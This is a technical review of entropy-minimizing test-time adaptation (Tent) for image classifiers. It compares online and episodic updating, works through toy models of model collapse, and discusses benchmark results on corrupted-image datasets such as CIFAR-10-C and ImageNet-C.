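# Online and Episodic Updating in Entropy-Minimizing Test-Time Adaptation

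## What is carried over and what is reset

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model during use, based on the unlabelled inputs it receives. It is used to counter distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data and accuracy drops as a result. Yu, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give the example of a driving system trained on sunny days that then has to handle rain and fog. The foggy images have no labels, and the training images are often unavailable because the maker keeps them private or they are too large to ship with the model.

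Much of the later work in this area builds on Tent (short for "test entropy"), a method that Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues proposed in 2020. Tent adapts a classifier by making its own predictions more confident. After each batch of test inputs, a small gradient step changes less than 1% of the network's parameters. Online updating carries these changes forward to the next batch, while episodic updating restores the trained values after every batch or input. In *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) reviewed the settings of earlier methods and found no consensus on whether to reset.

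### The numbers that Tent changes

An image classifier passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer holds many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers that responds to one kind of feature. Normalization layers sit between the layers that detect features and put every channel on a standard scale. For a value x in some channel, the layer computes

x' = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ is the channel's mean and σ is its standard deviation. The layer computes these normalization statistics from data. The scale γ and the shift β are the affine parameters, which training sets by gradient descent.

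Batch normalization, the most common kind of normalization, measures μ and σ over the current batch during training and keeps running averages of them. After training, the layer normally applies these stored averages to every input, but they are wrong when the input distribution shifts. Suppose a channel had mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in training, and fog changes these to 0.4 and 0.5. A value of 1.4 is now two standard deviations above the mean, but the stored statistics leave it at 1.4. Statistics from the foggy batch turn it into (1.4 − 0.4)/0.5 = 2, which is what the later layers received during training for a value two standard deviations above the mean.

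BN-adapt only recomputes the normalization statistics from each test batch. It takes no gradient step and needs no memory of earlier batches. It is the most important baseline for Tent because Tent includes the same step. In their tables, Wang and colleagues call it "BN" or "norm", Yu and colleagues call it "PredBN", and Zhao and colleagues call it "BN_Adapt".

### Entropy in place of labels

Tent then adjusts γ and β. Doing that by gradient descent requires a quantity to minimize, and without labels the usual measure of error is not available. Tent uses the entropy of the prediction,

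H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the classes and p is the probability that the model assigns to each. Take three classes and natural logarithms. A hesitant prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 has entropy 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03, close to the maximum of log 3 ≈ 1.10. A confident prediction of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 has entropy 0.39. Complete certainty has entropy 0.

The formula doesn't use the label, so if the right answer is the second class, the confident prediction above is wrong and its entropy is still 0.39. Wang and colleagues justify minimizing entropy by observing that, on corrupted images, predictions with lower entropy are more often correct and heavier corruption brings higher entropy. These correlations describe a model's predictions without adaptation, so they do not by themselves establish that reducing entropy will reduce errors. Only adaptation experiments can determine whether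 it does.

Minimizing H for a single prediction also has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on the class that already leads, whether or not it is correct. Wang and colleagues guard against this by averaging the entropy over a batch whose inputs all share the same γ and β, so that an update has to suit many images at once. This protection is missing when there is only one input, which is one reason that case is hard.

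### One round of the loop

Before the first batch, Tent discards the stored normalization statistics, hands every γ and β to an optimizer and freezes all other weights. Each batch then goes through four operations:

1. The batch runs forward through the network. Every normalization layer in turn computes μ and σ from this batch and applies its current γ and β.
2. The last layer yields class probabilities, and Tent outputs them as the predictions for the batch.
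3. Tent averages H over the batch and runs backward through the network to get the gradient of that average with respect to each γ and β.
4. The optimizer moves each γ and β a little against its gradient.

The gradients have a simple form. Write L for the average entropy and x̄ = (x − μ)/σ for the standardized value, so that x' = γx̄ + β. For one channel, with sums over all its values in the batch, the chain rule gives

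∂L/∂γ = Σ (∂L/∂x') · x̄  and  ∂L/∂β = Σ ∂L/∂x'

Plain gradient descent with learning rate η then sets γ ← γ − η ∂L/∂γ, and likewise for β. (*Tent*'s diagram of the method has a plus sign here, but the published code subtracts the gradient, as minimization requires.) Changing γ scales the channel and changing β shifts it up or down, in both cases for every input, so Tent cannot make finer adjustments. When Wang and colleagues let the gradient change all the network's weights instead, the result never improved on the unadapted source model.

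The program's configuration file, Facebook's *conf.py*, sets one step per batch, a batch size of 128 and the Adam optimizer with a learning rate of 0.001. Wang and colleagues used the same settings for small images. On ImageNet, they used batches of 64 and stochastic gradient descent with momentum at a learning rate of 0.00025.

### Two rules that differ in one line

Online and episodic updating share all four operations. In pseudocode, with "state" for the optimizer's internal memory:

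```
ONLINE
for each test batch x:
    p = model(x)                    # μ and σ come from x
    L = average entropy of p
    γ, β, state = optimizer step on L
    output p

EPISODIC
for each test batch x:
    γ, β, state = saved source values
    p = model(x)                    # μ and σ come from x
    L = average entropy of p
    γ, β, state = optimizer step on L
    output p
```

Online and episodic updating both compute new normalization statistics for each batch, so online updating carries over only γ, β and the optimizer's state. Tent is online by default, "with updates persisting across batches", according to a comment in Facebook's code, and a single setting in the same file makes it episodic.

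Episodic and online updating differ in how often the program resets the model. With a reset interval of T, the program restores the saved values before batch 1 and again after every T batches. Updating is episodic when T = 1 and online when there are no resets. With T = 10, batches 1, 11 and 21 start from the source model, while batch 10 starts from parameters already updated on nine batches. A larger T gives the parameters more time to adapt to the new conditions but also lets errors accumulate over more batches.

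A reset has to cover the optimizer as well. Gradient descent with momentum keeps a running sum of past gradients, v ← mv + g, where g is the new gradient and m is a number such as 0.9. It moves the parameters along v, so if a reset restores γ and β but keeps v, gradients from earlier batches still affect the next step. Adam's running averages of the gradients and their squares carry over in the same way unless they are also reset. From a clean state, Adam's first step moves each parameter by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. One step therefore changes the source model very little, since at the default rate of 0.001 a γ of 1 becomes 0.999 or 1.001.

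*DomainAdaptor* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of keeping the optimizer's momentum when the weights are reset. They ran Tent on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and restored the weights after each batch. Accuracy was 80.47% when the momentum was also cleared, almost the same as BN-adapt's 80.44%, and 80.79% when it was kept. The difference is barely larger than the ±0.28 and ±0.19 reported for the two Tent results, so it is weak evidence of a benefit, but the second run was not truly episodic because momentum carried over between batches. In *tent.py*, a public copy of Wang and colleagues' program with extra lines for other kinds of normalization layer, the reset function correctly reloads both the model and the optimizer from copies saved at the start.

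### Predict first, update afterwards

In the four operations above, the prediction comes before the update. Wang and colleagues chose this order for efficiency and note that the update therefore "only affects the next batch (unless forward is repeated)". A second forward pass would let a batch benefit from its own update but would require more computation.

The order has a consequence for episodic updating that is easy to miss. Write φ for all the affine parameters together, φ₀ for their values in the source model, and f(x; φ) for the network's predictions on batch x, with normalization statistics from x itself. BN-adapt outputs

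f(xₜ; φ₀)

for batch t. Tent with one step outputs f(xₜ; φₜ₋₁) and only then computes φₜ from the gradient. Under episodic updating, the reset has just replaced φₜ₋₁ by φ₀. The output is f(xₜ; φ₀) again, which is BN-adapt's prediction to the last digit. The program still computes a gradient and still changes γ and β, but the next reset wipes out the change before any prediction can use it. The learning rate makes no difference, and neither does the optimizer.

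In *tent.py*, the function for a single step computes the network's outputs and their entropy, updates the parameters, and returns the outputs from before the update. The main function first resets the model if the episodic setting is on, then runs the configured number of steps and returns the outputs of the last one. With K steps per batch, the returned predictions therefore reflect K − 1 updates on that batch. If K = 1 and the model is reset before every batch, they reflect no updates at all.

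Exact equality requires three conditions. Both methods must see the same batches, because the statistics depend on which images share a batch. Both must use only the batch's statistics, without mixing in the stored ones. The network must have no layers that behave randomly in training mode, because *tent.py* switches the whole model into that mode, whereas *norm.py*, the program for BN-adapt, switches only the batch-normalization layers. If the model has dropout, which zeroes random activations during training, Tent will keep dropping activations at test time and the predictions will differ. Standard residual networks have no dropout, so they meet this condition.

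Vision transformers usually use layer normalization, which computes μ and σ separately for each input during both training and inference. There are no stored statistics to replace, so BN-adapt has no effect, and one-step episodic Tent without a second forward pass gives the same predictions as the unadapted source model.

For general K and T, the number of updates behind the prediction for batch t, counted from the last reset, is

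K · ((t − 1) mod T) + K − 1

The first term counts the steps on earlier batches since the reset, and K − 1 counts the steps on the current batch before its last forward pass. An episodic run with K = 2 makes the same predictions as one that takes a single step and then a second forward pass, because the reset discards the second update. In an online run the two differ because the second update carries over to the next batch, so the parameters take two steps per batch instead of one.

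Offline adaptation, unlike either rule, first updates on the entire test set, for one or more passes (epochs), and only then predicts. Every prediction therefore draws on every test input, including later ones. This suits a finished archive of images, but not a car, which needs predictions during the drive. The table shows which updates precede a prediction in each case, for a test set of N batches and one step per batch.

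| Procedure | Updates behind the prediction for batch t | Batches used in those updates |
|---|---|---|
| BN-adapt | 0 | none |
| Episodic, no second forward pass | 0 | none |
| Episodic, second forward pass | 1 | t |
| Online, no second forward pass | t − 1 | 1 to t − 1 |
| Online, second forward pass | t | 1 to t |
| Offline, one epoch | N | 1 to N |

### The corruption benchmarks

Most experiments on these rules use three sets of artificially damaged images that come from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. Each set applies 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy JPEG compression, to the test or validation images of a well-known dataset. Each type is applied at five levels of severity, which gives 75 damaged copies of each image.

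- CIFAR-10-C has 10,000 small images (32 by 32 pixels) per copy, in 10 classes.
- CIFAR-100-C has 10,000 images of the same size per copy, in 100 classes.
- ImageNet-C has 50,000 larger images per copy, in 1,000 classes.

Some papers count 19 corruption types because they include four extra ones that researchers often reserve for tuning. Papers also report either an average over all five severity levels or the result at level 5 alone, the most severe, and these figures are not comparable.

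Every image in a copy has the same corruption, so a run through a single copy tests adaptation to stationary shift. The size of the copy also limits how many updates an online run can make. At Tent's batch sizes, a copy of CIFAR-10-C has 79 batches and a copy of ImageNet-C has 782. With one update per batch, predictions for the last batch of an ImageNet-C copy come after 781 updates, and predictions for the average batch come after about 390. An episodic run on the same images makes each prediction after zero or one update.

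### Reading published tables

Results listed as "online" in a table usually come from runs in which the researchers reset the model at some point. *In Search of Lost Online Test-time Adaptation* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) defines the online setting as one where the model returns to its source state after each domain, such as a single type of corruption. Updates therefore carry over within a domain but not into the next one. These resets are easy to arrange on a benchmark because the experimenter knows where each corruption ends, but a deployed system usually gets no such signal. Researchers call the setting without resets between domains "continual" test-time adaptation.

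The order of prediction and update also varies, at least in papers' definitions. Yu and colleagues define online adaptation as updating the parameters on a batch and then classifying that batch with the updated parameters, and they define their version of episodic updating, "test-time batch adaptation", in the same order. A one-step episodic run differs from BN-adapt under that definition, but not under Tent's default order, which predicts before the update. To interpret an "episodic Tent" row, a reader has to check the number of steps and whether there is a second forward pass, and a paper's formal definition may not match the program that produced its numbers. The results sometimes show which order was used. In the PACS experiment of Zhang and colleagues, keeping the momentum changed the accuracy of one-step runs that restored the weights after every batch. Leftover momentum could not have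 affected those predictions under Tent's default order, so the runs must have predicted after the update.

Zhao and colleagues report that an episodic version of Tent beats BN-adapt on CIFAR-10-C, with 26.9% error against 27.5%. Their procedure takes up to 50 steps on each batch, then uses the true labels to pick the best of the resulting models. No deployed system can perform this oracle selection. The candidates include the unadapted parameters, so the episodic version cannot do worse than BN-adapt on any batch. Its small lead of 0.6 points is an estimate of the most that episodic entropy steps could add there.

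"Episodic" has a second meaning in this literature. Hoang's *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Episodic Testing Scenarios* uses it to describe the test data, in which the same environments recur while the model keeps adapting without resetting its parameters.

The equality with BN-adapt can mislead, but it is also useful. Any table that compares BN-adapt with one-step online Tent, on the same batches and without a second forward pass, also compares episodic with online updating, even if the word "episodic" doesn't appear. The ImageNet-C result in *Tent* is one such comparison, with 49.9% error for BN-adapt and 44.0% for online Tent. The CIFAR results in the same paper don't provide this comparison because Wang and colleagues adapted offline in those experiments.

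Such a comparison measures the whole effect of entropy minimization, because entropy minimization does not affect the episodic model's predictions. It cannot separate the benefit of adapting to the current batch from the benefit of keeping updates from earlier batches. Separating them requires a second forward pass or several steps for both models, so that the episodic model predicts with its updated parameters before the reset.

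## What a toy model predicts about repeated entropy steps

A classifier with one normalization channel and two classes is small enough to work through by hand, and repeated entropy steps can either repair it or ruin it. Let a be the standardized value of the channel for some input. The affine parameters turn it into

m = γa + β

and the classifier uses m as its logit, the score from which it computes a probability. The first class gets p = σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the second gets 1 − p. The prediction is the first class when m is positive, so the decision boundary lies at a = −β/γ.

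### The pull of a single input

With two classes, the entropy is H = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p). Its derivative with respect to p is −log(p/(1 − p)), which equals −m because m is the log of the odds. The derivative of p with respect to m is p(1 − p). Multiplying the two gives

dH/dm = −m·p(1 − p)

Since m changes by a when γ changes by one, and by one when β does, a gradient step with learning rate η sets

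β ← β + η · mean[m·p(1 − p)]

γ ← γ + η · mean[m·p(1 − p)·a]

where the mean runs over the batch. Call m·p(1 − p) the pull of an input. It has the same sign as m, so each input pulls towards the class that the model already prefers for it. The pull is zero at m = 0, peaks at 0.224 when m is about 1.54 (a probability of 0.82), and then fades, to 0.015 at m = 6. Moderately confident inputs therefore steer the update, and very confident ones hardly matter.

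Kang and Guo (2026), in *CAMA*, prove the counterpart for any number of classes. A descent step on the logits changes the logit of class k in proportion to p(log p + H), where p is that class's probability and H is the prediction's entropy. The largest increase always goes to the leading class. For a three-class prediction of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the values are +0.168, −0.052 and −0.116. The result assumes that each input's logits can move freely. In Tent, all inputs share γ and β, so the update from one input can move another input's logit in the wrong direction.

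### One shift at two scales

Suppose that training put the class centres at a = 1 and a = −1, and that a shift adds 0.5 to every value of a. Take one input at each shifted centre, 1.5 and −0.5. The source model, with β = 0, still classifies both correctly, but the second class is now closer to the boundary, so inputs scattered around its centre will cross it more often. The boundary should move to 0.5, halfway between the shifted centres, which requires β = −γ/2.

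| | γ = 4 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of the input at 1.5 | 6 | 1.5 |
| Its pull | +0.015 | +0.224 |
| Logit of the input at −0.5 | −2 | −0.5 |
| Its pull | −0.210 | −0.118 |
| Mean change in β, divided by η | −0.098 | +0.053 |
| Correct β | −2 | −0.5 |

At γ = 4, the model is so confident on the input at 1.5 that this input contributes almost no gradient, and the other input moves β in the right direction. At γ = 1, neither input is past the peak of the gradient magnitude, so the one farther from the boundary has the larger gradient and β moves the wrong way. The direction changes at γ ≈ 1.66. The shift is the same in both columns, and only the source model's confidence differs.

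With η = 0.1, the first step at γ = 4 changes β by −0.0098, about half a per cent of the distance to −2. An episodic model that updates before predicting makes every prediction with only that one small change, and if it predicts first, the update doesn't affect its predictions at all. Online updating accumulates the steps, so if γ stays at 4, β is halfway to −2 after about 137 steps and eventually settles there.

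If γ stays at 1 and updates accumulate, each step makes the next one larger. After about 66 steps, β passes 0.5 and the model assigns both inputs to the first class. From then on, both inputs push β in the same direction, so no later step can correct the error.

Tent also updates γ, which changes the second case. Starting from γ = 1 and β = 0, β rises to only about 0.12 in the first 40 steps. By then γ has grown to about 1.7, the balance between the pulls has changed, and β turns back towards the correct side. A larger shift prevents this recovery. With a shift of 0.8, the inputs are at 1.8 and −0.2, and the source model still classifies both correctly. When both parameters are updated, the second input crosses the boundary after about 55 steps and stays on the wrong side. A reset every 25 steps would prevent the crossing, but the input would still move towards the boundary between resets.

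The example leaves out a step in which Tent recomputes normalization statistics. With only these two inputs, that step would subtract the 0.5, and β would have nothing to correct. The example therefore fits a network with layer or group normalization, which computes statistics separately for each input, better than one with batch normalization.

### What entropy cannot distinguish

At γ = 4, the correct β is a local minimum of the average entropy, which is 0.09 there. A very large positive or negative β puts every input in one class and brings the average entropy arbitrarily close to zero. Small steps from β = 0 still end at the correct β because it is the nearest local minimum.

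Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, found the same trivial minimum for whole distributions instead of single inputs. They drew two equally common classes from Gaussians centred at 1 and −1, each with variance 1, started from the best possible classifier, and computed the expected entropy for different positions of its boundary. Expected entropy was lowest for a classifier that always predicts −1, both when they shifted the test data by 1 and when they didn't shift it. This shows where the minimum is, but not whether a small learning rate would reach it or how many steps that would take.

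Once a model has collapsed, minimizing entropy cannot restore it. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) points out that the gradient vanishes when predictions are perfectly confident, whether or not they are correct. In the two-class model, an input with a logit of 8 has a pull of only 0.003, so the parameters would barely move even if the stream returned to normal.

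### Growing scales and unbalanced classes

If β = 0, the update of γ has a simpler form:

γ ← γ + η · γ · mean[a²·p(1 − p)]

Every factor in the added term is positive when γ is positive, so each step enlarges γ. An input on the wrong side of the boundary adds to γ exactly as much as its mirror image on the right side. A larger γ multiplies all logits without moving the boundary, so the model becomes more confident and makes the same predictions as before. (If β is not zero, γ can also shrink, because an input's logit and its value a may then have opposite signs.)

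Unbalanced classes push β towards the majority class. Suppose the inputs are again at 1 and −1, with no shift, and the first class supplies 80% of them. At γ = 1 and β = 0, each input has a pull of size 0.197. The two classes pull in opposite directions, so the mean update of β is 0.8 × 0.197 − 0.2 × 0.197 = 0.118 times the learning rate.

Batch normalization does not prevent this. It centres the batch on a mean near the majority class, so the standardized inputs become 0.5 and −2. The majority class is now close to the boundary, and β would have to rise to 0.75γ to put the boundary back at the midpoint between the classes. Entropy steps push β upwards, so at first they correct the shift that normalization caused. But at the midpoint, a majority input and a minority input push β equally hard in opposite directions, and majority inputs outnumber minority inputs four to one, so the updates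 overshoot. An episodic model discards the overshoot, while an online model carries it into later batches, where the mix of classes may be different.

### How far the parameters can drift

For plain gradient descent, the distance from the source model has a simple upper limit. Let G be the largest size that the gradient reaches. Each step then moves the parameters by at most ηG, and after n steps without a reset

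‖φₙ − φ₀‖ ≤ η · n · G

where φ again stands for all the affine parameters. This limit grows for as long as the stream lasts. With K steps per batch and a reset interval of T, at most KT − 1 updates lie behind any prediction made in Tent's default order, so the limit is η(KT − 1)G however long the stream is. For one-step episodic Tent it is zero.

The same limit determines how much correction resets can prevent. In the two-class model no pull exceeds 0.224, so with η = 0.1, β needs at least 90 steps to move from 0 to −2. With one step per batch and T = 10, β can move at most about 0.2 in either direction between resets. This prevents collapse in the example at γ = 4, but it also prevents nine tenths of the correction.

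The limit depends on the optimizer. Momentum of 0.9 can make steps up to ten times as long, because the running sum of past gradients can reach G/(1 − 0.9). At Tent's ImageNet settings, the 781 updates before the last prediction on an ImageNet-C copy could add up to 1.95G, compared with 0.195G without momentum. Adam's steps seldom exceed the learning rate by much, so 78 updates on a CIFAR-10-C copy at a learning rate of 0.001 can move a γ by roughly 0.08. These figures are upper limits, and gradients that point in different directions from batch to batch partly cancel. In a deep network, G has no fixed value like 0.224, because it depends on all the layers above the parameter.

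A short distance does not guarantee a good result either. In *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification*, Shamsi, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran DeYO, an entropy method that filters out unreliable inputs, five times on images with heavy zoom blur. They fed it one image at a time and changed only the random seed. The five runs ended at almost the same entropy (0.241 to 0.249) and distance from the source model (0.88 to 0.95), but their accuracy ranged from 32.9% to 45.1%. Distance and entropy are therefore weak evidence of whether the model moved in a useful direction.

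### A stable run and a collapsing run

Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) studied collapse in a slightly larger toy model in *RDumb*, their paper proposing periodic resets. The model has two input channels, a batch-normalization layer, and a linear layer that combines the channels into one logit. They trained it on two Gaussian classes whose centres lie along one direction, the signal. For the test data, they rotated everything by 20 degrees and added noise that was strongest almost at right angles to the signal. Tent then updated the two batch-normalization scales for 60,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, with all 300,000 points in a single batch. The model had no β to learn because the data were already centred.

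Press and colleagues changed only the strength of the noise. With a variance of 4 in its strongest direction, the model reached scales that gave high accuracy and stayed there. With a variance of 25, accuracy also improved at first, but further steps led to a state of low entropy and low accuracy. The ratio of the two channels' scales determines which direction the classifier relies on. Strong noise spreads the points far apart, so a classifier that relies on the noise can be confident about most of them. An early gain in accuracy is therefore no evidence that further steps are safe, even on a stationary shift.

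The model also predicts that the scales grow overall. Without β, multiplying both scales by a common factor multiplies m by the same factor. The dot product of the scales with their update is therefore η · mean[m²·p(1 − p)], which is positive. One scale may shrink, but the length of the vector (γ₁, γ₂) increases at every step in both the stable and collapsing runs.

Press and colleagues looked for this growth in a real network by running their method without its resets on a ResNet-50, using a long stream of gradually changing corruptions. The adapted weights grew in every layer, but the growth became visible only well after accuracy had collapsed, too late to serve as an early warning. They concluded that penalizing large weights would not be enough to prevent collapse. *ZeroSiam* (2025) lists two shortcuts by which deep models reduce entropy without learning anything useful: inflating the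 logits and aligning them all with one dominant class. The two-class model has both, the first through γ and the second through β.

Press and colleagues chose the angles and noise levels to produce the two outcomes, so their model proves that entropy steps alone can cause collapse but not how often they do. They used all the data as one batch, which removes the randomness of small batches. The model also leaves out class imbalance and changing shifts, both of which matter in deployment. It does not predict how long a deep network takes to collapse. In the same paper, Tent failed on long ImageNet-based streams but had not collapsed on CIFAR-10-C after 100 million images.

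### Errors that feed on themselves

*Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2023) studies what happens to a model that learns from a steady stream of wrong predictions. Its toy classifier doesn't use entropy. It models each of two classes as a Gaussian cluster on a line and assigns each input to the cluster more likely to have produced it. After each batch, a cluster's estimated mean moves a fraction α of the way towards the average of the inputs just assigned to it, and its estimated variance is updated in the same way. The classifier starts with the correct means and variances, and the proportions of the two classes never change.

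Hoang and colleagues then introduced errors by hand. They relabelled some inputs that the classifier had correctly assigned to class 1, so that a share ε of the inputs labelled 0 really belonged to class 1. Let D be the distance between the true class centres, d the distance from the estimated mean of cluster 0 to the true centre of class 1, and p₀ the proportion of class 0. They proved that one update changes d by at most

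α · p₀ · (D − d/(1 − ε))

A negative value means that cluster 0 is moving into the other class, which happens whenever d is greater than (1 − ε)D. At the start d equals D, so any error rate above zero starts the drift. If ε stays at 0.2, the cluster is certain to keep drifting only until d has fallen to 0.8D. For complete collapse, where the model labels everything 0, ε must keep rising until it equals the proportion of class 1 in the data. Drift can itself raise ε, because cluster 0 captures more class 1 inputs as it moves towards that class.

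In their simulation the centres were 0 and 2, both variances were 1, and α was 0.05. They flipped 10% of the correct class-1 labels in each of 600 batches of ten, and the two clusters merged into one. The theory gives the merged cluster a mean of 1 and a variance of 2, the mean and variance of all the data. Without the flipped labels, the estimates stayed close to the truth.

The formula also predicts that classes with nearby centres merge more easily. Hoang and colleagues saw this pattern when a deep model collapsed on CIFAR-10-C and classified almost every animal as a deer and vehicles as airplanes. They think a collapsed model can recover only by being reset to the source parameters. In the toy model, a reset returns d to D, which interrupts the rise in ε, while a smaller α only slows the drift.

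The main gap in this analysis is that it doesn't explain where the errors come from. The researchers introduced them, always in the same direction, and the classifier was stable without them. The theorem therefore describes what happens to a model that keeps making one-sided mistakes, but it does not show that entropy minimization produces such mistakes. The updates also average inputs instead of following an entropy gradient, so the formula can't be used to choose a safe learning rate or reset interval for Tent.

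### The bias before the first update

Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* that these one-sided errors start in the unadapted model's predictions, because a distribution shift pushes some classes across fixed decision boundaries, and that entropy steps then enlarge the imbalance. They compared predicted class shares before and after adaptation for ResNet-50 models with group normalization. Two of their test sets contained tissue images from hospitals not seen in training, and two came from ImageNet-C.

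| Test data | Class | True share | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 4 | Normal tissue | 49.8% | 62.8% | 52.4% |
| Hospital 5 | Normal tissue | 49.6% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Gaussian noise, level 3 | Christmas stocking | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Fog, level 5 | Geyser | 0.2% | 25.5% | 99.3% |

The two hospitals resemble the two-class model with both parameters free. In that model, a shift of 0.5 corrected itself but a shift of 0.8 ended in collapse, under the same rule and from the same source model. Entropy minimization removed most of a moderate bias at hospital 4, but at hospital 5, where the bias was severe, it made the classifier predict only one class. Four cases can't locate the threshold between correction and collapse, and they don't rule out that some other property of the severe shifts caused both the initial bias and the collapse.

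Kang and Guo prove a result that applies past the threshold. If every input in a batch has the same leading class, the average probability of that class is at least e^(−L), where L is the batch's average entropy. Reducing L to 0.1 therefore forces the average to 0.90 or more. They derived the result for vision-language models, which match images to text descriptions, and they attribute the shared leading class to corruption that makes the features of different images more alike. The bound holds for any classifier, but the proof assumes that the whole batch already agrees. At hospital 5, 15% of the predictions still disagreed before adaptation, so the proof does not cover how entropy steps eliminated them.

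## Benchmark comparisons when the shift stays the same

Online updating should help most on a stationary shift, because every batch needs roughly the same correction. The toy models don't show how large the benefit is in a real network, or how much of it a model could get from the current batch alone. Zhao and colleagues measured both in TTAB, a benchmark that runs Tent and several other methods with online and episodic updating on the same data.

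### How TTAB compares the two rules

Zhao and colleagues used oracle selection to estimate the best result each method could reach. In their episodic runs, they used the true labels to pick the best of up to 50 steps on each batch, or up to 25 on the larger datasets to save computation.

Oracle selection alone fails online. When each batch started from the parameters that did best on the previous batch, accuracy rose over the first several batches and then fell quickly. The parameters that do best on one batch can be a bad starting point for the next. For online runs, Zhao and colleagues therefore combined oracle selection with a grid search over learning rates and numbers of steps, and reported the best result.

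The experiments used a ResNet-26 for the CIFAR sets and a ResNet-50 for larger images. All used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, corruptions at level 5 where corruption was applied, and three random seeds. Three test sets contain no artificial corruption. PACS and OfficeHome each show the same classes in four styles, and CIFAR-10.1 has about 2,000 new photographs, collected to resemble the original CIFAR-10 test set as closely as possible. The table gives error in per cent, and the last columns give the two differences.

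| Test set | Source | BN-adapt | Episodic Tent | Online Tent | BN-adapt minus episodic | Episodic minus online |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 27.5 | 26.9 | 21.7 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 56.5 | 54.6 | 49.9 | 1.9 | 4.7 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 72.3 | 70.3 | 61.9 | 2.0 | 8.4 |
| PACS | 39.5 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 22.7 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| OfficeHome | 39.2 | 39.6 | 38.4 | 37.6 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
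| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 18.6 | 17.9 | 0.4 | 0.7 |

### How much of the gain needs accumulation

The last two columns add up to the total effect of entropy minimization in an online run. On ImageNet-C the total is 10.4 points, of which 2.0 come from steps on the current batch alone and 8.4 (81%) appear only when updates carry over from one batch to the next. This accumulated share is 90% on CIFAR-10-C, 71% on CIFAR-100-C and 69% on PACS, but 40% on OfficeHome, where the total effect is only 2.0 points. The standard deviations over the three seeds are 0.2 or less on these five datasets, so the differences are not seed noise.

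Episodic updating keeps most of the improvement from online updating on some datasets, because it also recomputes the normalization statistics. On CIFAR-10-C, online Tent reduces error by 22.6 points and episodic Tent by 17.4. On ImageNet-C, the reductions are 20.5 and 12.1 points, so resetting the model after every batch loses about two fifths of the improvement.

Two other entropy-based methods in the benchmark, SAR and Conjugate PL, also performed better online than episodically, by 2.6 and 4.0 points on CIFAR-10-C and by 11.5 and 7.8 points on ImageNet-C. But carrying over updates raised the CIFAR-10-C error of MEMO, a method designed for single images, from 38.1% to 85.2%.

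SHOT, the most informative contrast, updates the whole feature extractor instead of only γ and β, and its loss also rewards predictions that spread over the classes. On CIFAR-10-C it reached 21.6% episodically and 21.0% online. One batch therefore contained enough information to match online Tent's 21.7%, at least when labels were used to choose the stopping point. Tent seems to need many batches on this set partly because of its loss and its few adjustable parameters, not only because of a shortage of data. On ImageNet-C, SHOT gained 5.6 points from carrying updates over between batches, so adjusting more parameters did not make one batch sufficient there.

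### Shifts where adaptation does harm

On CIFAR-10.1, episodic and online updating both do worse than no adaptation. Recomputing the normalization statistics adds 6.2 points of error, and entropy steps then remove 0.4 points with episodic updating and 1.1 with online updating. Both rules recompute the statistics, so resetting the affine parameters can't prevent most of the harm. The difference between the rules is uncertain, with standard deviations of 0.4 and 0.2. Wang and colleagues likewise found no improvement from Tent on CIFAR-10.1, or on ImageNetV2, a set made by repeating ImageNet's collection procedure.

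Waterbirds gives the largest gap between the rules. Its makers cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto other backgrounds, so that a classifier that relies on the background will fail on some combinations of bird and scene. TTAB reports the error on the worst of these groups:

| Test set | Source | BN-adapt | Episodic Tent | Online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 29.1 | 38.1 | 37.7 | 24.2 |
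| ColoredMNIST | 85.6 | 83.9 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Online updating turned a loss of 8.6 points into a gain of 4.9, but Zhao and colleagues attribute Tent's success on Waterbirds to "impractical model selection techniques". Without labels, a user could not tell which settings produce the 24.2, so the gain is weak evidence that online updating helps in practice.

ColoredMNIST consists of handwritten digits in two colours, and the relation between colour and label changes between training and testing. Random guessing would give 50% error, so a source model with 85.6% error is relying on colour when it now usually predicts the wrong label. Neither online nor episodic updating fixes this, because making the model more confident doesn't correct its reliance on the wrong feature.

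### Networks without batch normalization

Zhao and colleagues repeated the corruption tests on networks with group or layer normalization, where BN-adapt has no effect. The difference between the source model and episodic Tent on these networks therefore comes entirely from the entropy steps on the current batch.

| Network | Test set | Source | Episodic Tent | Online Tent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
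| ResNet-26, group normalization | CIFAR-10-C | 30.9 | 30.0 | 36.8 |
| ResNet-50, group normalization | ImageNet-C | 70.4 | 69.9 | 76.8 |
| ViT-Small, layer normalization | CIFAR-10-C | 14.2 | 12.6 | 8.1 |
| ViT-Base, layer normalization | ImageNet-C | 66.9 | 66.1 | 43.3 |

Episodic updating lowers error by 0.5 to 1.6 points in all four cases. Online updating cuts ViT-Base's error by more than a third, but both residual networks perform worse with it than with no adaptation, even though the shift stays the same throughout each run.

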